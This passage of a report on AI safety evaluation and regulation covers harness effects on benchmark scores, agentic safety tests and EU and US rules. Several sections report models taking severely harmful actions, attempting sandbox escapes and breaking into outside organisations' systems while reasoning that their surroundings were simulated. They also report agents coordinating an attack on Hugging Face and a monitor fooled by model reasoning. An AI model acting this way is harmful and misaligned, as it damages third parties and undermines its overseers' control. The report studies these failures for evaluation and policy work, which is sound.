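where *D* is the number of safe answers without a harness, *M* the number with ordinary map-reduce and *O* the number with the options restored. For Opus the numbers were 189, 157 and 186, so the options recovered 29 of 32 lost answers, or 91%. They recovered 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and nothing for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the missing information from the added instruction.

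Some of the loss came from how answers were scored. With map-reduce, the scoring software could not parse 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

Users of real products seldom supply answer options, so this part of the loss might not affect them. But a harness that drops answer options could also drop something important, such as an allergy that a patient mentions at the start of a long message. How much is lost depends on the details of the harness. In a small comparison with 50 BBQ questions and the same model, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version in the commercial framework LangChain that includes the original question in every call lost 4.

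### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

The missing options led Gringras to ask how much the answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
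| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, scoring 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus led by 75% to 60% in open-ended answers.

These differences reflect both the format and the grader, because software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could explain some of the gains, though a judge that was equally lenient everywhere would have raised the MMLU score too. The estimates have also changed. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, with the same open-ended score but a multiple-choice score of 83.0%.

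Grading has caused problems in other evaluations too. According to the same post, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the disagreement to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long it allowed answers to be. Gringras also compared a keyword search for refusals with a model as judge. The keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

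### When the agent can do harm

None of these questions allowed a model to do any damage. The ReAct agent had a calculator and a notepad, and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. A model may correctly answer that nobody should delete a customer's files without permission, and then delete them anyway forty steps into a difficult task. Question-and-answer tests cannot detect this because they don't involve permissions, a long history or obstacles that the agent might try to get around.

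Two studies that Gringras cites tested agents with tools. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of the scenarios that gave agents an opportunity for it. In Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases, none of 16 models behaved safely more than 60% of the time. Gringras also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training could make a model behave well in chat without stopping it from misbehaving in agent tasks.

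Anthropic published similar tests of its own models in September 2026. An automated auditor simulated the computers and people that each agent dealt with. One scenario was a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The other consisted of programming and data tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the exercise, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, and how often it tried to cross the sandbox boundary:

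| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did serious harm in a third of the exercises, so neither result would have predicted the other. Anthropic warns that the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often customers give agents impossible tasks.

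A deeper problem is that the models may have noticed the simulation. In every harmful run of the cybersecurity exercise, the model's written reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The design of the test harness affects how often this happens. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a harness that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this harness than in Petri, the public version of Anthropic's auditing tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios of this type to test whether models sabotage safety research, and also measured whether the models could tell a test from real use.

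### A simulation with a live internet connection

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered the opposite error in its own records, where models had taken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the solution. In three incidents, models gained access to the systems of outside organisations, and a wider search later found a fourth.

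If the connection had been closed, similar behaviour would have harmed nobody, and the testers might have recorded it as evidence of skill. The test environment therefore affected both what happened and what the result meant.

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. Six weeks later it withdrew part of this judgement. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to continue a task when doing so could cause harm. It also regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

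The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which researchers changed the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from a point in the original record. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that received single tool results, without the preceding history, were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

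The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped unprompted once it realised where it was, and Anthropic's first report treated this as encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5% of attempts.

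These experiments are good evidence that the misconfiguration was not the whole cause. But Anthropic both trained the models and ran the experiments, and it has asked METR to investigate independently.

The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have. It later ran several safeguards over the records of the first three incidents. The cyberattack filters would have stopped all three. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run resembled an ordinary exercise. A third safeguard, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without access to the model's reasoning but only about 1% with it, apparently because the reasoning insistently described everything as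 simulated. A safeguard's results therefore also depend on what information the surrounding software gives it.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber filters off. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43 and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The 9 out of 43 may not reflect Mythos 5's normal rate, even for this challenge. One agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, where later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible within the rules.

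UK AISI says that these conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been better at noticing a test.

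### What a safety report has to state

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, which often leave out details that a customer would need. As of early 2026, Gringras had found no major model card that gave the answer format of its safety benchmarks, let alone scores for both formats. Anthropic reports results from its internal auditing harness in every system card, but outsiders who try to check these with Petri, the public version, are using a different harness with fewer features. The GPT-5 system card gives separate scores for the models behind ChatGPT's router, but these help only if the customer knows which model will answer.

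Anthropic's account of its failed tests is unusually informative about configuration, and it allows a comparison with ordinary use of Claude Code:

| What to state | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Claude Code in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Four models, including an early version and an internal one | A released model |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Cyber filters and product monitoring off | Cyber filters on, with auto mode in many sessions |
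| Instructions | Retrieve a hidden text; no list of permitted targets | The customer's request and project rules |
| What the model is told about its environment | A simulation without internet access | Whatever the customer and the harness tell it |
| Actual environment | The live internet | The customer's files, accounts and network |
| Length of a run | 10 to 34 hours of active work | Anything from one step to a long session |

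With so many differences, the incidents are weak evidence of how often a programmer's agent will attack a stranger, but better evidence of what could happen to a customer who sets long, nearly impossible tasks and removes the safeguards. A reassuring result can fail to carry over for the same reasons. If an agent passed its tests with auto mode on, the result doesn't cover a company that runs the same model in its own harness without an equivalent check.

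Evaluators would close much of this gap by following Singapore AISI's guidance to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, in a sandbox that protects live systems. Singapore AISI also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. Anthropic's experience suggests checking, before the first run, that the environment matches its description. For harnesses that chain several calls, Gringras recommends measuring how many of the safety instructions reach the last one.

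The report should also give the answer format, the grader, the treatment of unreadable answers and the number of runs. An agent that does something harmful in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of doing nothing harmful in 100 independent runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 harmless runs are weak assurance for a product with a million users. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to name the failures that are unacceptable at any rate, and to have any that occur fixed and retested.

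Tests that fit one product this closely are hard to compare with tests of another, and Singapore AISI lists comparability among the unsolved problems. A hospital's assistant and a bank's assistant could both pass thorough tests without anyone learning which is safer. Evaluators can partly address this by also running a small set of common tests on both systems. They can repeat the product-specific tests whenever the model, harness, tools or permissions change.

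## How European and American rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The main American rules on advanced AI apply to companies, usually those that train the largest models. A firm that builds a harness around somebody else's model can therefore have duties under the AI Act but none under the corresponding laws of California and New York.

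### Systems and models in the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2 with the amendments. The article applies the Act to providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market. A provider is a company or other body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

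The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and become part of many different systems. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has no word for the harness, which is part of the system.

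| | AI system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties depend on | The purpose for which the provider intends it | The model's capabilities, with training compute as a rough measure |
| Lighter duties | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and mark AI-generated content | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
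| Heavier duties | For high-risk uses: manage risks, allow human oversight and show compliance before sale | For models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and adds no duties for most systems, according to the European Commission. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment. An agent's legal class can therefore change with its instructions. The Act places few duties on the maker of a coding agent, but if the maker rewrote the system prompt and sold the agent as a tool for ranking job applicants, the agent would be a high-risk system even though its model and harness code had not changed.

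"Systemic risk" means a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

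Ownership affects who enforces these rules. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes the AI Office the supervisor of most systems built on such a model if the same company or corporate group developed both. Exceptions include systems in medical devices and courts. Claude Code would be in this category because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness. When Cursor's agent runs on one of Anthropic's models, the AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority normally supervises the agent.

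### One training run, one model

Developers keep changing a model after its first training, so a law about models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide that rule. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

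The guidelines start from the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is legally the same model. OpenAI's February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant would therefore have created a new model only if it involved a new pre-training run. The provider has to keep the model's documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing it.

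This definition prevents a provider from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it is too broad for reporting test results, because two versions from the same pre-training run can have very different refusal rates. It is also hard for outsiders to apply. They can't tell from the names of GPT-5's fast and reasoning models whether the two share a pre-training run and therefore count as one legal model.

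Many of the neural networks in a product are not general-purpose models. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it used more than 10²³ FLOP in training and can generate language, or images or video from text. A network that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold. An embedding model that helps to search a company's documents would normally fall outside the definition too, and would legally be only part of the system.

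### How a product puts its model on the market

Under the guidelines, a model is placed on the market when its provider first offers it in the EU through an API, as a download, or inside a chatbot or mobile app. A company that builds its own model into its own product has duties for both. OpenAI, for instance, could not avoid the model rules by offering a model only through ChatGPT.

If one firm supplies the model and another builds the product, the first is the provider of the model and the second may be the provider of the system. This holds even if the model reaches the EU only inside the second firm's product. But if the supplier has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that puts the model into a product there becomes the model's legal provider, even though it had no part in training it.

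Internal use is harder to classify. The guidelines cover models used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not meant to release. If OpenAI used it only for research, the model rules may not have applied to it, even though it helped attack a real company. If OpenAI later released a version from the same pre-training run, the incident would be part of a regulated model's history.

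### A firm that adds only a harness

Suppose a start-up takes another company's model, leaves the weights alone and builds a harness that lets it work for hours with many tools. The start-up would become the provider of a modified model only if it had modified the model in a way that significantly changed its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the European Commission uses the ratio

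*M* / *C* > 1/3

where *M* is the training compute used for the modification and *C* is the training compute of the original model. A firm that can neither find out nor estimate *C* uses 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it does not. The limits for *M* are then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The start-up did no training, so *M* and the ratio are both zero. The criterion is only indicative, so someone could still argue that the harness changed the model's capabilities significantly. Switching to Claude Code, for example, raised Claude Opus 4.5's SWE-bench Pro score by almost ten points. But the argument would probably fail because the rule requires a modification of the model. The guidelines refer to a firm modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which suggests that integration alone is not a modification. The start-up is most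 likely only the provider of a system, which leaves it with few duties if that system is a coding agent.

Fine-tuning rarely reaches the threshold either. With a fixed number of active parameters, a third of the compute means roughly a third of the training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 4.9 trillion. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would use about 0.007% of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

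The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat similar modifications to large and small models differently. But compute is a poor measure of changes in safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse dangerous requests by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Such a change could be significant under the guidelines' general test even though it uses far less than a third of the original compute.

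A firm that crosses the line has to document only its modification and the new training data, not the history of the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

### The compute threshold for a mixture of experts

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

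*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is their maximum speed in operations per second, and *U* is the share of that maximum they achieved. The second method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large dense language models, the guidelines allow a shortcut:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the total number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

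For a mixture of experts, the choice of parameter count can determine the result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Total | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

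The larger figure is 18 times the smaller one. The guidelines define *P* as total parameters but offer the shortcut only for dense models. The Act's threshold concerns the computation used in training, so active parameters are the right ones to count, because an expert that doesn't run for a token performs no operations on it.

The hardware method confirms this. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, which can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed only 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, far fewer than the 6.0 × 10²⁵ that the total-parameter calculation gives. The active-parameter figure implies that they ran at about 17% of their maximum, which is plausible.

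The real total is somewhat higher than 3.3 × 10²⁴, because the shortcut leaves out some of the attention computation and all later training, but it would have to triple to reach the threshold. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, which would not change the result.

The difference matters to developers of open-weight models because a free and open-source licence can exempt a general-purpose model from many documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 was on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet whichever duties apply.

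Newer mixture-of-experts models reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold more easily. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross it after about 16 trillion training tokens. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters would lower that to 0.6 trillion tokens.

Counting operations follows the Act, but it probably understates what large mixtures can do. Li and colleagues found that adding experts improved their models even when the number of active parameters stayed the same. A developer could therefore build a more capable model without crossing the compute threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, since the Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the amount of data and the model's capabilities.

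### Which computations count

For models with systemic risk, developers generally have to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the ten best, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a larger model that it uses as a teacher in distillation. A small model can therefore gain capabilities from a large one without the large model's training compute being included in its total.

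Two products that give users similar abilities could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of how their models are combined. Suppose a company trains four separate models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. If it joins their weights into one mixture, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues did with smaller models, the guidelines require it to add up the training compute, which comes to at least 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the threshold. If it puts the four models behind a request router instead, each remains a separate model below the threshold, because the threshold has no rule for adding up the models in a product.

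For models like FlexOlmo, whose experts come from several organisations, the provider under the guidelines is usually the project's coordinator, but sometimes the whole consortium.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some kind of interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems then both apply. The Commission calls its view preliminary.

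Each set of rules covers part of what makes an agent different from a chatbot. Under the system rules, an agent must not manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities, and its provider may need to build in safeguards against this. An agent with a high-risk purpose must also meet the stricter requirements. Under the model rules, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. So abilities that a model has only when it is given tools can affect the legal status of the model itself.

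Groups of agents, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, fit less well. The Commission notes that some people use "agentic AI" for combinations of several agents, but it doesn't say when such a group becomes one system. The 2026 amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. This listing affects who may check a high-risk agent but creates no duties itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible subject for its future work.

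### Harnesses in the Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily use the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the model rules. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But providers who sign it recognise that they should consider the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

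The Code is more specific about testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories have to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. Example methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and changing the computing power available for each answer. A provider would find it hard to justify testing only the bare model if likely attackers could build a good harness.

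Most signatories must also use outside evaluators and give them adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this can include access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Testing these versions helps estimate the worst that a determined attacker could achieve, but is less useful for estimating how an ordinary customer's agent behaves with its filters on.

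The original developer therefore has to anticipate harnesses like the start-up's, while the start-up, which knows most about its own harness, has no duties under the safety chapter. Whether the harness was "foreseeable" is open to dispute if it turns out to be much better than anything that existed when the developer ran its tests. The Code reduces this problem by requiring assessment throughout the model's life. Developers run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by factors such as the tools available to the model or the computing power it uses when running. They also have to review their safety framework if a model's capabilities have changed materially.

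Commitment 8 of the Code requires a provider to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's teams failed to connect several warning signs, a weakness that no test of the model would have revealed.

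Following the Code does not guarantee that a provider complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that only formal harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. Providers that don't sign the Code must explain how else they will comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

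### What regulators may inspect, and from when

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission examine much more than a model's weights. The Commission can request access to the source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. It can also ask for the same access as the provider's employees and have the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation. These powers could help determine, for example, whether an unexpected result from a hosted model came from the weights or from the software that served them.

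The amendment postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines; transparency rules for systems |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI systems for sexual images of children and of identifiable people without their consent; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
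| August 2, 2027 | Model duties for models on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A model provider can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

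The EU can now enforce its rules for models but not most of its rules for high-risk systems. If a recruitment firm sold a badly designed hiring agent today, data protection and discrimination law would apply to it, but the Act's high-risk requirements would not. An agent already on the market in December 2027 will come under those requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date, and replacing the model inside it could well be such a change. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

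### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold through pre-training alone, whereas the highest token count among the examples in the EU guidelines is 36 trillion.

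The model's size determines which companies the law covers, but most duties concern what the company does. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state a summary of each assessment of risks from internal use. Any developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

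SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's model rules, because not all of its duties depend on a release. But it defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify under that category. It might qualify under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

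SB 53 would impose no duties on the start-up with the harness, or on a firm that fine-tuned somebody else's model with a small amount of compute, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of training compute. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion, and SB 53 contains no broad set of product rules.

New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on large developers of frontier models and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5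 million, whereas the EU's calculation leaves out the teacher model's training compute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a presidential order issued the same day made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to AI beyond human ability. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and appoint outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments apply to the companies as organisations, so a firm that only builds harnesses has no commitments under the accord unless it joins.

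| Rule | What brings it into effect | What it mainly addresses | Does it cover a firm that adds only a harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules | A general-purpose model reaches the EU market | Models, with some duties on how the company manages risk | Usually not |
| EU system rules | A system reaches the EU market or goes into use there | Products and their uses | Yes, but the duties may be light |
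| SB 53 | A company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies, with a report for each new model | No |
| RAISE Act | A large company develops a frontier model | Companies | No |
| White House accord | A company agrees to it | Companies | Only if it joins |

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because its safeguards were inadequate (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible.

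In the PocketOS accident, different companies supplied the model, the harness and the database. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had trained the models, ran the tests and operated the package store through which the agents communicated, so it cannot easily blame another supplier for the way these parts worked together. Most of the agents also ran on a model that was not for sale, so a rule that covered only products on the market would not have applied to them.

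What OpenAI's staff knew may matter more than where the model ended and the harness began. Some had seen agents using a message board weeks earlier, and the company let the tests continue without monitoring the agents' reasoning. California could argue from these facts that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen agents organise on this scale before.

The lawsuit is therefore a good test of whether a developer must answer for what its agents do during its own experiments. It will be less useful for deciding cases like that of the start-up with the harness. If the start-up's agent had attacked Hugging Face, a court would also have to decide how much the model's developer and the start-up should each have done to prevent it.

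## Arguments for assessing the model, the system, the agent or the developer

A claim that an AI product is safe could be about its model, the assembled system, the agent operating in its environment, the chain of suppliers or the company behind it. Researchers disagree about which of these to assess, and European and American lawmakers have also based their rules on different ones. Much of the disagreement arises because people want assessments to inform different decisions.

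### The model

One argument for assessing the model is that the same weights may run in a chatbot, a coding agent and thousands of other companies' products. If evaluators find that a model can help someone design a virus, the finding matters for all of these products, and rediscovering it in each would be wasteful. Someone who steals the weights can also run them without the developer's filters and permission rules. The weights also limit what a harness can achieve. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more of Liu and Han's hard tasks than any other model in each of the three harnesses.

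In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI that rest on a property of the model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from one simple process, which is training a network to predict a very large amount of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The calculation starts from the loss, or log-perplexity:

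*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | all earlier tokens; *θ*)

Here *t*ᵢ is the actual token at position *i*, and *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. Perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*. If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

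According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for limits. It stays the same if the model reasons at length before answering or runs in a better harness, so it doesn't depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation. It also reflects improvements that a count of training compute can leave out, such as the gains Li and colleagues got from adding experts.

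A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the policy proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if a lab broke it.

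Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

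Such a limit would also give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or they could spend the waiting time on better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises both concerns. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another treats the word as a single token with a probability of 0.25, they predict the word equally well, but their losses per token are 0.69 and 1.39. Developers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, but they would still need to agree on the test text.

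These are good objections to using loss alone, but they don't show that the model is the wrong unit to assess. Reinforcement learning changes the weights too, so a test run once training is complete is still a test of the model. Pachocki also proposed common limits based on loss together with other measurements, as Kaplan acknowledges.

However, Kaplan's own proposal covers more than the model. According to Faisal, it combines a capability score for the fully trained model, tests of how well a model can evade the software that monitors it, and an estimate of how much AI contributes to the pace of AI research. The evasion tests require a monitoring system, and the estimate describes what happens inside a company.

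### The system

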